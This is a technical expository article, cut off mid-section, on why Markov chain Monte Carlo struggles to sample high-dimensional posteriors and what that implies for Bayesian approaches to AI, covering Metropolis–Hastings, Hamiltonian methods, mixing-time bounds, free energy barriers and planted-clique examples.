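# Sampling from posterior distributions in high dimensions: why Markov chain Monte Carlo struggles and what that means for Bayesian approaches to AI

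## What posterior sampling is and how Markov chain Monte Carlo does it

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning about unknown quantities with probabilities. It starts from a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce the data that someone observes. The model supplies a prior, which is the probability of each setting of the unknowns before any data arrive, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each setting once the data are in:

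$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknowns and $D$ for the data. The denominator is the normalising constant, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. For continuous unknowns, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose a car will not start. On any morning, the battery is flat with probability 0.10 and the tank is empty with probability 0.05, independently. The car fails to start 2% of the time with neither fault, 90% of the time with only a flat battery, and always with an empty tank.

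| Fault | Prior | Likelihood of not starting | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.855 | 0.02 | 0.0171 | 0.112 |
| Battery only | 0.095 | 0.90 | 0.0855 | 0.560 |
| Tank only | 0.045 | 1.00 | 0.0450 | 0.295 |
| Both | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.0050 | 0.033 |

The four products add up to 0.1526, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The two faults were independent in the prior but are dependent in the posterior. The probability of an empty tank is now about 33%, but it would drop below 6% if the driver found that the battery was flat. Such dependence is typical, so in general the unknowns cannot be worked out one at a time.

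### Why the sum is hard and why samples are enough

With $n$ possible faults, each present or absent, there are $2^n$ cases, and the normalising constant is a sum over all of them. Murray (2007), in *Advances in Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, illustrates how long such a sum would take with 100 binary variables. The universe is about $2^{98}$ picoseconds old, and a processor at the time needed about $2^{10}$ picoseconds per instruction. At one instruction per case, the sum would take about four thousand times the age of the universe.

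Whether the sum is feasible also depends on how the variables interact. If the 100 variables form a ten-by-ten grid in which only neighbours interact, we can treat each row as a single variable with 1,024 settings and sum row by row, which is almost instantaneous. Exact algorithms for hidden Markov models rely on a similar chain structure. The same method is infeasible for a fifty-by-fifty grid, because some group of variables would have $2^{50}$ joint settings.

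Most uses of a posterior do not need the whole table anyway. They need averages: the probability that the battery is flat, or a prediction of the next observation, which is the average of the model's predictions over all settings of the unknowns, weighted by the posterior. Averages are easy to estimate from samples. Murray compares the task to finding the mean salary of the world's statisticians, which nobody would attempt by asking every one of them. Given $S$ independent draws $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(S)}$ from the posterior,

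$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta)] \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(\theta^{(s)}),$$

with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{S}$. In the car example 400 draws would give the probability of a flat battery, 0.593, to within about 0.025. The same 400 draws would do about as well for one fault among a hundred, since the number of unknowns does not enter the formula.

Getting the draws is the hard part. The simplest general approach, rejection sampling, draws points from an easier distribution and discards some so that the rest follow the posterior. If the mismatch between the two distributions halves the fraction of points kept with each dimension, then in 100 dimensions the method keeps one point in $2^{100}$.

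### Metropolis–Hastings

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) allows draws to depend on each other. It runs a random walk over the settings of the unknowns, in which each move depends only on the current state. The moves are designed so that, in the long run, the share of time the walk spends in any region equals that region's posterior probability. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces the idea to a 1953 paper by Metropolis and colleagues, who simulated a system of idealised molecules. Hastings generalised the method in 1970.

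From the current state $x$, the algorithm first proposes a new state $x'$ from some distribution $q(x' \mid x)$ that is easy to draw from, often a small random change. It then computes the acceptance ratio

$$a = \frac{p(x')\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)\, q(x' \mid x)}$$

and moves to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, a)$. Otherwise it stays at $x$ and counts $x$ once more. The posterior $p$ appears both above and below the line, so the normalising constant cancels. Prior times likelihood is all that the computer ever evaluates.

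Suppose the chain is at "battery only", and the proposal rule is to pick one of the two faults at random and flip it. If the rule picks the battery, the proposed state is "neither". Flipping back is just as likely, so the $q$ terms cancel as well, and $a = 0.0171/0.0855 = 0.2$. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.63. That is above 0.2, so the chain stays at "battery only", which enters the record a second time. For a move from "neither" to "battery only", the ratio would be 5, and the chain would always accept.

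This produces the right frequencies because the chain's distribution approaches the posterior and then stays there. If many such chains are already distributed according to the posterior, then in one step a fraction $0.560 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.2 = 0.056$ of them moves from "battery only" to "neither", and $0.112 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.056$ moves the other way. The acceptance rule makes the flows cancel like this for every pair of states, a property called detailed balance, so the distribution doesn't change. If the chain can also get from any state to any other, and does not cycle with a fixed period, its distribution approaches the posterior wherever it starts. These conditions do not determine how fast this happens. Even here, the chain can only pass between the two most likely states, "battery only" and "tank only", through an unlikely one, which is a mild case of the bottlenecks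 that theorems on Markov chains address.

The same method applies to spaces far too large to list. Diaconis (2008) describes a chain that decodes a message in a substitution cipher. Each state is a guess at which letter each symbol stands for, and each proposal swaps two entries of the guess. The score measures how plausible the decoded text is, based on how often each letter follows each other letter in a long book such as *War and Peace*. There are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible guesses for 26 letters, but each step compares only two of them.

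### Gibbs, Langevin and Hamiltonian methods

Gibbs sampling resamples one variable, or one block of variables, from its distribution given the current values of all the others. If the battery is flat, a Gibbs step sets the tank to empty with probability $0.005/(0.0855+0.005)$, about 0.055, whatever its previous value. A Gibbs step is a Metropolis–Hastings proposal with an acceptance ratio of one, so it is never rejected, and there is no step size to choose. This made Gibbs sampling easy to automate, and the BUGS software could build Gibbs samplers from a short description of a model. Gibbs sampling is slow when two variables are strongly correlated, because the current value of one nearly determines the other and the chain can only move in small steps.

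Langevin methods apply to continuous unknowns and use the gradient of the log density, which points uphill towards more probable settings. In the form that Prasad (2025), in *A Critical Review of Monte Carlo Algorithms*, sets out, the proposal is

$$x' = x + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla \log p(x) + \epsilon z,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The normalising constant drops out again, because the gradient of a constant is zero. With an accept-or-reject step at the end this is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. One can also leave that step out, and the chain then settles on a distribution slightly different from the target, with an error that depends on the step size.

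Hamiltonian Monte Carlo adds momentum, which Neal illustrates with a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height $U(x)$ is minus the log of the density. Each iteration gives the puck a new random momentum, simulates its path in small numerical steps, and proposes its final position. The acceptance probability is $\min(1, e^{H - H'})$, where $H$ and $H'$ are the total energy, potential plus kinetic, at the start and the end. An exact simulation would conserve energy and accept every proposal, so the acceptance test only corrects for numerical error.

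Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores faster because it keeps moving in a consistent direction. A random walk covers a distance proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ steps, while a puck that keeps its heading covers one proportional to $n$. Neal compared the two methods on a 100-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1.00, matching computing time by allowing 150 random-walk updates for every Hamiltonian trajectory of 150 steps. After 1,000 iterations, the Hamiltonian estimates of the means were about ten times more accurate for most of the variables. *Algorithmic warm starts for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Zhang, Altschuler and Chewi, 2026) describes the method as now the main one used in the mainstream packages Stan, PyMC, NumPyro and TensorFlow. It needs continuous variables and a gradient, so it could not run on the car example as it stands. Neal also judges it neither more nor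 less vulnerable than other methods that make local moves to isolated modes, which are regions of high probability with low probability between them.

### Mixing time and effective sample size

To say how long a chain needs, one first has to measure how far its current distribution $\mu$ is from the target $\pi$. The usual measure is total variation distance,

$$d_{TV}(\mu, \pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |\mu(x) - \pi(x)|,$$

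which is also the largest amount by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance is below a threshold, commonly 1/4, from any starting point. For the car example one can do the sum by hand. The worst start is "tank only", and the distance from there runs 0.71, 0.56, 0.44, 0.36, 0.29, 0.24, so the mixing time is five steps. For real models nobody can do this. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, remark that for a chain on $2^{100}$ states one may not know whether it mixes in 1,000 steps or in $2^{50}$.

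Even after a chain has mixed, successive states resemble each other. The autocorrelation $\rho_t$ is the correlation between values of some quantity $t$ steps apart, and it determines the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chain's $N$ correlated ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t}$$

If the correlation is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and so on, the denominator is 19, and 1,000 draws are worth about 53 independent ones. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) caution that this figure applies to only one quantity at a time. A chain can be efficient for estimating a variable's mean but poor for estimating its tails.

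The starting point matters, and a warm start is a starting distribution already close to the target. *Optimal dimension dependence of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2020) defines this formally as one under which no event is more than $M$ times as probable as under the target, for some modest $M$. A cold start has no such guarantee. In high dimensions, the natural choice of starting at the peak of the density is a cold start, because hardly any of the probability is there. For a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of the probability lies about 100 units from the peak.

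Zhang and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on this Gaussian, starting from its peak. With the large steps that work well from a warm start, the chain rejected almost every proposal and stayed near the origin. With steps small enough to be accepted, it moved very slowly. In $d$ dimensions the computation required grows like $d^{1/4}$ from a warm start and $d^{1/2}$ from a cold one, which here is 10 versus 100, ignoring constants. They fix this by leaving out the accept-or-reject step at first, accepting some bias until the chain reaches the bulk of the distribution, and then switching the step on. Altschuler and Chewi (2023), in *Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts*, had already done the same for Langevin methods. The basic guarantees are for smooth densities with a single well-shaped peak, though both papers extend them to somewhat wider classes.

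### Why a chain that looks settled may not have converged

In practice people run several chains and compare them. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023) describes a typical analysis in Stan, which uses four chains, each with 1,000 warm-up iterations to discard and 1,000 to keep. The standard check is a statistic called $\hat{R}$, roughly the spread of all the chains pooled divided by the typical spread within one chain. A value well above 1 means the chains are in different places, even if each looks steady by itself.

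An $\hat{R}$ near 1 is only limited evidence that the chains have converged. Vehtari and colleagues simulated sets of four chains in which one had only a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. The traditional $\hat{R}$ stayed well below the usual cutoff of 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. They proposed a rank-based version with a stricter cutoff of 1.01, and recommended at least four chains and a total effective sample size above 400. They acknowledged that the new statistic "can be defeated too".

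Any such check can fail when a posterior has two equal peaks far apart and all four chains start near the same one. The chains will agree with each other, $\hat{R}$ will be close to 1, and the effective sample size will look healthy, but the samples will miss half of the probability. Scattered starting points help only if one of them falls near the second peak, and in a high-dimensional space there may be no way to know where to put them.

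Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time test can diagnose convergence for all chains, whichever statistic it uses. This holds even if the test receives the chain's transition rule, its starting state and a correct upper bound on its mixing time, and only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its target by time $t$ from one that is still far away at some constant multiple of $t$. The result concerns the worst case, and the chains that statisticians run may be easier to diagnose. Even so, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, still called diagnosis "an essentially unsolved problem".

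### The Bayesian picture of AI

The same scheme can serve as a design for an intelligent machine. Its builders write down a generative model of the world, perhaps as a probabilistic program, or have the machine learn one from data. The machine conditions the model on everything it has observed and picks the action with the best expected outcome under the posterior. An expected outcome is an average, so good samples would be enough for choosing actions as well as for forming beliefs. But the unknowns now include the layout of a room, the intentions of the people in it and the laws that govern both, and the machine has to act while the action is still useful. Can any algorithm draw adequate samples from a posterior of that size in the time available? If a general-purpose Markov chain cannot, does the world have enough structure for a more specialised method to exploit?

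## Theorems on how long Markov chains take

A posterior over the layout of a room and the intentions of the people in it has a great many unknowns. Theorems on Markov chains show that the number of unknowns alone slows sampling only to a limited extent. For a well-shaped target, the number of steps grows like a modest power of the dimension $d$, so a chain can still be fast in a million dimensions. Exponential running times come from the shape of the distribution, and a bad shape can make a chain too slow to use in as few as 100 dimensions.

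### How the number of steps grows with dimension

The sharpest results concern product targets, in which the $d$ unknowns are independent and all have the same distribution. Sampling from such a target doesn't require a Markov chain, since each unknown can be drawn separately, but it isolates the effect of dimension. The chain accepts or rejects a proposed move in all $d$ unknowns at once, and each unknown adds a small error to the log of the acceptance ratio. The step size therefore has to shrink as $d$ grows, or the chain rejects nearly every proposal.

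Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, derive the rates for many methods from one argument. Suppose a proposal with step size $h$ causes an error of order $h^\nu$ in each coordinate. The symmetry of the Metropolis–Hastings rule makes positive and negative errors largely cancel, which leaves an average error of order $h^{2\nu}$. The total over $d$ coordinates is about $d\,h^{2\nu}$, which stays near one if $h$ shrinks like $d^{-1/(2\nu)}$. A chain that changes direction at random then needs about $1/h^2 \approx d^{1/\nu}$ steps to travel a distance of one. The value of $\nu$ is 1 for random-walk Metropolis, which ignores the gradient, and 3 for the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm.

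Hamiltonian Monte Carlo keeps moving in the same direction, so it needs only about $1/h$ small steps to travel the same distance. Its error over a trajectory is of order $h^2$ per coordinate, with an average of order $h^4$. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues proved in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (2010) that $h$ should therefore shrink like $d^{-1/4}$. The last column below comes from *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) and includes a further factor of $d$, because each evaluation of the density or its gradient takes longer with more unknowns.

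| Method | Steps | Steps at $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, ignoring constants | Best acceptance rate | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | $d$ | 1,000,000 | 0.234 | $d^2$ |
| Langevin | $d^{1/3}$ | 100 | 0.574 | $d^{4/3}$ |
| Hamiltonian | $d^{1/4}$ | 32 | 0.651 | $d^{5/4}$ |

Dobson and colleagues also show how to use more accurate numerical integrators to build gradient-based proposals with exponents arbitrarily close to zero.

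These rates assume a smooth density and a chain that has already reached its target distribution. A cold start near the peak of a Gaussian slows the Langevin algorithm much as it slows Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The analysis in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) implies that the Langevin algorithm then needs about $d^{1/2}$ steps instead of $d^{1/3}$. Yang, Roberts and Rosenthal (2019) call the independence assumption unrealistic in *Optimal Scaling of Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithms on General Target Distributions*, and prove that the 0.234 rule for random-walk Metropolis still holds under conditions that allow dependent coordinates.

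A chain can also run in polynomial time without independence if the log density is smooth and strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Many posteriors meet this condition only near their peak. Altmeyer (2022), in *Polynomial time guarantees for sampling based posterior inference*, uses this for generalised linear models, which include regressions for counts and for yes-or-no outcomes. He shows that, with $n$ observations, nearly all of the posterior lies in a small ball around the true parameters and that the log-likelihood is strongly concave inside it. Outside the ball he replaces the log-likelihood with a concave substitute, on which a Langevin chain converges quickly. He then proves that a chain on the original posterior, started in the ball, takes so long to leave it that the substitution hardly matters. The number of steps grows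 polynomially in $n$, the number of parameters $p$ and the accuracy.

The guarantee holds only if the chain starts inside the ball. For these regressions, known estimators can compute such a starting point in polynomial time, but Altmeyer notes that finding one may be hard in other models. The guarantee also lets the number of parameters $p$ grow with the number of observations $n$, but only up to a constant times $n^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha > 1$ measures how smooth the unknown function is. With a million observations and $\alpha = 2$, the limit is about 16 times the constant.

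### The bottleneck bound

To prove that a chain is slow, it is enough to find one region that it rarely leaves. Let $\pi$ be the target distribution, $P(x,y)$ the probability that the chain moves from $x$ to $y$ in one step, and $A$ a region with $\pi(A) \le \tfrac12$. For a chain in equilibrium, the probability that a given step leads out of $A$ is

$$Q(A, A^c) = \sum_{x \in A,\; y \notin A} \pi(x) P(x,y).$$

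Dividing by $\pi(A)$ gives the bottleneck ratio $\Phi(A) = Q(A,A^c)/\pi(A)$, also called the conductance. It is the chance that a chain at a typical place in $A$ leaves on its next step.

Now start the chain from the target distribution restricted to $A$. To be outside $A$ after $t$ steps, it must have crossed the boundary at one of them, and the probability of a crossing at any particular step is at most $\Phi(A)$. So the probability of being outside is at most $t\,\Phi(A)$. The target puts at least half of its probability there. The total variation distance is therefore at least $\tfrac12 - t\,\Phi(A)$, and it stays above $\tfrac14$ until $t$ reaches $1/(4\Phi(A))$. The region with the smallest ratio gives the strongest bound:

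$$t_{\text{mix}} \ge \frac{1}{4\Phi_*}, \qquad \Phi_* = \min_{\pi(A) \le 1/2} \Phi(A).$$

In the car example, the worst region consists of every state except "battery only". Its ratio is 0.165, so the bound is 1.5 steps, while the true mixing time is five. The bound is loose, but that matters little when $\Phi_*$ is exponentially small. Conversely, a chain with no narrow bottleneck must mix fairly fast, because, as *Rapidly Mixing Markov Chains* (2016), a survey of proof techniques, explains, conductance determines the rate of mixing up to a square.

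One rarely has to calculate the flow. *Slow mixing of Gibbs sampling for the quantum Curie-Weiss model* (2026) reviews a version with three regions, in which the chain cannot jump from $A$ to $C$ without landing in $B$, so every exit from $A$ is an arrival in $B$. In equilibrium, the chain cannot arrive in $B$ more often than it is there, so $\Phi(A) \le \pi(B)/\pi(A)$. This bound assumes nothing about the algorithm except that its steps are too short to jump over $B$.

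### Two peaks

Consider an equal mixture of two unit Gaussians in $d$ dimensions, centred at $(1, \dots, 1)$ and $(-1, \dots, -1)$. The midpoint between the centres is the origin, at a distance $\sqrt d$ from each. Each Gaussian's density there is $e^{-d/2}$ times its peak value, or about $1/22{,}000$ of the peak at $d = 20$ and $1/(5 \times 10^{21})$ at $d = 100$.

In high dimensions, most of the probability lies away from the density's peaks, so the density ratio needs checking as a guide. Projecting the distribution onto the line through the two centres gives a one-dimensional mixture of unit Gaussians centred at $\sqrt d$ and $-\sqrt d$, whose density at zero is $e^{-d/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. A chain that moves at most 0.1 along this line per step can change sides only by landing in $B$, the layer of thickness 0.1 halfway between the centres. The bound is about 68,000 steps at $d = 20$ and about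 $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ at $d = 100$, which would take half a million years at a billion steps a second.

Momentum hardly helps Neal's puck cross the ridge. Along the line, the puck's momentum and its position relative to its own centre are both close to standard Gaussian. The puck clears the ridge only if the sum of their squares exceeds about $d$, which again has probability around $e^{-d/2}$.

The split is also hard to notice. Each coordinate alone follows an equal mixture of unit Gaussians at 1 and $-1$, which has a single flat-topped peak, so plotting the true distribution of each unknown separately would not reveal two modes. But anyone who knows the distribution's form can easily sample from it by tossing a coin to choose a centre and adding Gaussian noise. Adding a proposal that sends $x$ to $-x$ would also fix the chain.

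Bottlenecks can appear suddenly as a single parameter changes, even when the number of unknowns and the chain's moves stay the same. The Ising model is a grid of $n$ sites, each plus or minus, in which neighbouring sites tend to agree with a strength $\beta$. *Lower Bounds on Mixing* (Oveis Gharan, 2017) presents a classic result on Gibbs sampling for this model. Below a critical strength the chain mixes in about $n \log n$ steps, and above it the chain needs at least $e^{c\sqrt n}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. The proof for large $\beta$ shows that, to get from mostly plus to mostly minus, the chain must pass through configurations with a nearly unbroken boundary across the grid. Flipping every site on one side of a boundary of length $\ell$ removes the disagreements along it and multiplies the probability by $e^{2\beta\ell}$. There are at most $2\sqrt n\,3^\ell$ such boundaries, so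 once $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac12 \ln 3$, these configurations are improbable even taken together.

### One peak and still exponential time

A chain can face a bottleneck even when the density rises steadily towards a single peak. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ from the peak is proportional to $r^{d-1}$, which grows rapidly with $r$ when $d$ is large. The probability of a shell is its volume times the density, which falls as $r$ grows. Shells at intermediate distances can therefore have lower probability than those on either side, and physicists call this a free energy barrier.

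Suppose there are 100 unknowns, each with a Gaussian prior of variance $1/100$, so that nearly all prior probability lies at a distance of about 1 from the centre. Suppose the true parameters are at the centre, and the log-likelihood rises towards it, slowly at first and then steeply. The table gives natural logarithms, up to constants.

| Distance from the truth | Shell volume | Prior density | Likelihood | Posterior density | Posterior probability of shell |
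|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −50.0 | 0 | −50.0 | −50.0 |
| 1/3 | −108.8 | −5.6 | 20 | 14.4 | −94.3 |
| 1/10 | −228.0 | −0.5 | 300 | 299.5 | 71.5 |

The posterior density increases all the way to the centre, and the innermost shell holds almost all of the probability. But the middle shell has $e^{44}$ times less probability than the outer one. A chain that starts at distance 1 and moves in small steps has to pass through the middle shell, which takes on the order of $10^{19}$ steps. At each point on the way, so many more directions lead outwards than inwards that random motion carries the chain back.

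Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues proved in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors* (2022) that this can happen in non-linear regression with $N$ observations and a number of parameters proportional to $N$. In their examples, the expected log-likelihood has a single peak at the truth, is concave near it and decreases steadily with distance from it. With high probability, the posterior puts nearly all of its mass within a fixed small distance of the truth. A chain with short steps, started from a suitable point about two-thirds of a unit away, still needs at least $e^{cN}$ steps to reach that region, for a constant $c > 0$. The theorem covers the Langevin algorithm and the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson algorithm, a random-walk method popular for models based on differential equations.

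Longer steps would not enable these chains to explore the right region. Bandeira and colleagues point out that a chain with longer steps might land there by luck, but most of its next proposals would fall outside again. They leave open whether less local methods can get past the barrier.

How much this result threatens ordinary practice is debatable, because the regression function was constructed for the proof and the chain starts in the wrong place. In the radially symmetric case, an optimiser that followed the gradient would reach the peak, and a chain started there would already be in the right region. The result is also consistent with Altmeyer's guarantee, which assumes a good start and far fewer parameters than observations. It does rule out the common assumption that a single peak is enough for a chain to reach the right region from any starting point.

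### Starting points and stepping stones

Starting points can matter just as much when there are two peaks. Gheissari, Grant and Yu (2026), in *Mixing Times of Langevin Dynamics for Spiked Matrix Models*, study the recovery of a hidden vector $v$ of length $\sqrt N$ from a noisy matrix

$$M = G + \frac{\theta}{N} v v^{T},$$

where $G$ is symmetric random noise and $\theta$ is the strength of the signal. The vectors $v$ and $-v$ produce exactly the same matrix, so the posterior has two equal halves. They analyse Langevin dynamics in continuous time, without an accept-or-reject step. Once the signal is strong enough, the worst-case mixing time is exponential in $N$. From a uniformly random starting point it is only of order $\log N$.

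A random start works here because of the symmetry. Each side holds half of the probability and receives half of the runs, so the distribution over many runs is right even though no single run crosses over in any reasonable time. If one side held 90% of the probability, a start that favoured neither side would give the wrong proportions. The paper also shows that the exact exponential rate of the worst-case time equals a difference in free energy. For the posterior itself with $\theta = 5$, the formula gives roughly $e^{7.4N}$.

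What lies between the peaks matters too. Qin (2026), in *Decomposition Bounds for MCMC with Mixture Targets*, considers $p$ equally weighted components of the same log-concave shape, arranged along a path with neighbouring centres at most $\kappa$ apart. For random-walk Metropolis, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor

$$p^3 e^{L\kappa^2/4},$$

where $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the components and equals 1 for unit Gaussians. The two Gaussians in 100 dimensions have centres 20 apart, which gives $8e^{100}$. Adding nine more Gaussians between them, 2 apart, brings the factor down to $11^3 e$, or about 3,600. The distribution covers the same distance, but now has stepping stones. These are upper bounds, so a real chain may do better than either figure.

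Qin also shows that heavy tails can slow a chain even when the distribution has only one peak. For a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, his bound for random-walk Metropolis grows by a factor of 10,000 when the permitted error shrinks tenfold. A fixed step size that suits the centre is far too short for the tails. His bound for Gibbs sampling, which adapts its moves to the current scale, grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

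### What simulated tempering repairs

Simulated tempering helps a chain move between peaks by also sampling from flatter versions of the target. It adds an inverse temperature $\beta$ to the chain's state and samples from $\pi(x)^{\beta}$ for several values of $\beta$, from nearly 0 up to 1, which gives the target itself. When $\beta$ is small, the distribution is almost flat and the chain moves freely between peaks. The chain alternates between updating $x$ and proposing a move to a neighbouring value of $\beta$, and the user keeps only the samples from $\beta = 1$.

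Zhou (2025), in *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition*, proves that simulated tempering works for mixtures whose components are shifted copies of one smooth, strongly log-concave shape. If every centre is within $D$ of the origin, tempering with random-walk Metropolis needs a number of steps of order $d^2 \log^2 D \log(1/\epsilon)$ to get within $\epsilon$ of its target, with other parameters fixed. The guarantee requires a lowest $\beta$ of at most $1/(4LD^2)$ and a ratio between neighbouring values of $\beta$ of $1 + m/(L\sqrt d)$, where $m$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of the shape. Zhou also shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the dependence of these requirements on $D$ and $d$ cannot be relaxed.

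For the two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, the lowest $\beta$ is 1/400 and each rung's $\beta$ is 1.1 times the one below, which takes 64 rungs. On the lowest rung the density at the midpoint is only 12% below its value at the centres, so the exponential bottleneck is gone. The time then grows like $d^2$, apart from constants and logarithms. The user also has to weight the rungs so that the chain visits all of them, which means estimating a normalising constant for each.

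The condition that all components have the same shape matters. Suppose two peaks hold equal probability, but one is half as wide as the other in every direction. Raising the density to the power $\beta$ changes the narrow peak's share, relative to the wide one, by a factor of $2^{-d(1-\beta)}$. In 100 dimensions, with $\beta = \tfrac12$, that is about $10^{-15}$. A chain that moves freely at high temperature would almost never find the narrow peak, because volume again outweighs density.

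### Problems that are easy for other algorithms

The planted clique problem shows that a Markov chain can fail on a problem that is not hard. A clique is a group of vertices that are all connected to each other. The task is to find a clique of $k$ vertices that has been added to a random graph with $n$ vertices, in which each pair is otherwise connected with probability 1/2. With a million vertices, the largest clique that arises by chance has at most about 40 members.

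In 1992 Mark Jerrum analysed a Metropolis chain whose state is a clique. Each step picks a vertex at random and adds it if it is connected to every current member, or removes it with some probability if it is already a member. He proved that, from some starting points, the chain needs more than polynomial time to find a planted clique of size $n^\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ below 1/2. He wrote that the same result for some $\alpha$ above 1/2 would be "a severe indictment" of the method. Chen, Mossel and Zadik proved this for every $\alpha$ below 1 in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (2022).

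When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, one can find the clique by counting connections. Suppose a graph with a million vertices contains a planted clique of 31,623, so $\alpha = 0.75$. Each member has about 15,800 more connections than an ordinary vertex, while the standard deviation due to chance is 500. Sorting the vertices by their number of connections therefore puts the clique at the top of the list. Methods based on the eigenvectors of the graph's connection matrix can find smaller cliques, of order $\sqrt n$.

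The chain misses the planted clique because only a tiny minority of small cliques lie entirely inside it. From one of those, the chain could add any other planted vertex. From a typical clique of 15 vertices, about 30 others are connected to all 15 by chance, and only about one of the 30 belongs to the planted clique. By the time the clique has 20 vertices, the chain has almost nothing left to add.

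Jerrum proved only that some bad starting point exists. Chen and colleagues proved that the chain also fails from the natural starting point, the empty clique, at most temperatures. *Time Lower Bounds for the Metropolis Process and Simulated Annealing* (2023) notes that their result does not cover the case where the inverse temperature is a suitable multiple of $\log n$. Simulated tempering also fails from a bad starting point, because the same bottleneck is present at every temperature.

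A different Markov chain can also find planted cliques of order $\sqrt n$. In *Finding planted cliques using gradient descent* (2023), the state can be any set of vertices, whether or not they form a clique. A Gibbs sampler on this larger space, started from the full set of vertices at low temperature, finds the clique in a number of steps proportional to $n$. Plain gradient descent on the same space also succeeds from the full set, but fails from the empty one.

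Below $\sqrt n$ the problem does look hard. Kireeva and Bandeira (2025) explain in *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* that brute force can find a clique slightly larger than $2\log_2 n$, but nobody knows an efficient method for cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For a million vertices, the gap runs from about 40 to about 1,000. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) confirms that this was still true in September 2026, and lists the failure of Metropolis chains among the evidence that no such method exists. But Chen and colleagues have a good reason to discount that failure as evidence of hardness, which is that the chains also fail when the problem is easy.

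Parity equations are a starker example. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown bits, and each observation gives the exact sum of three randomly chosen bits, modulo 2. With a uniform prior, the posterior is uniform over all solutions of the equations. Gaussian elimination, the school method of solving for one unknown and substituting, finds every solution in at most about a billion simple operations. Tossing a coin for each undetermined bit then gives an exact sample.

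A chain that flips one bit at a time gets almost no guidance towards a hidden solution. If a guess has a fraction $q$ of its bits right, spread at random, it satisfies on average a fraction

$$\frac{1 + (2q-1)^3}{2}$$

of the equations. A random guess satisfies 50%, and a guess with 60% of its bits right satisfies only 50.4%. With a mild penalty for violated equations, the chain drifts among the half-right guesses, which are by far the most numerous. A heavy penalty tends to trap it at a wrong guess where any single flip breaks more equations than it mends. Elimination succeeds because it uses the algebra of the equations, which the chain never touches. It also depends on the observations being exact: with some wrong answers among them, the problem resembles those that cryptographers trust to be hard.

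### Applying the theorems to a real posterior

It is usually impossible to calculate the bottleneck ratio for a particular posterior, because that would require knowing where the probability lies. The conditions of the guarantees are just as hard to check. A user with a new model seldom knows whether a starting point is inside Altmeyer's ball, or whether all the peaks have the same shape.

Exponential lower bounds are difficult to apply for a different reason. They describe how the running time grows, but often without a usable constant. If a chain takes $e^{0.01N}$ steps for $N$ observations, it takes about 150 steps for 500 observations and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for 5,000. A chain can therefore work well on every problem tried so far and fail on one ten times larger.

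Full mixing may also be more than the user needs. In the spiked matrix model, a chain stuck near $v$ still gives correct estimates of any quantity that stays the same when $v$ is replaced by $-v$. Similarly, swapping two hidden units in a neural network changes the weights but not the predictions, so a chain does not need to visit every relabelled copy. Missing a mode does harm when that mode would lead to different predictions, but the mixing time does not distinguish such modes from redundant ones.

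A lower bound for one chain also does not apply to other algorithms, as elimination and counting connections demonstrate. Showing that no sampler can draw from a posterior efficiently requires an argument about the problem itself, such as a proof of NP-hardness or a reduction from a cryptographic task.

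## Theorems that bind every sampling algorithm

One can turn any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check into a posterior whose samples are all solutions. A sampler that was fast on all posteriors would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. This argument applies equally to particle methods, trained neural networks and algorithms not yet invented, because it doesn't depend on bottlenecks or free energy barriers, which slow down only Markov chains.

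### From a formula to a posterior

The standard puzzle is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula, find values of its true-or-false variables that make it true. A lecture from the University of Illinois uses the example

$$(X \lor Y \lor Z) \land (X \lor \lnot Y \lor \lnot Z) \land (X \lor W \lor Y).$$

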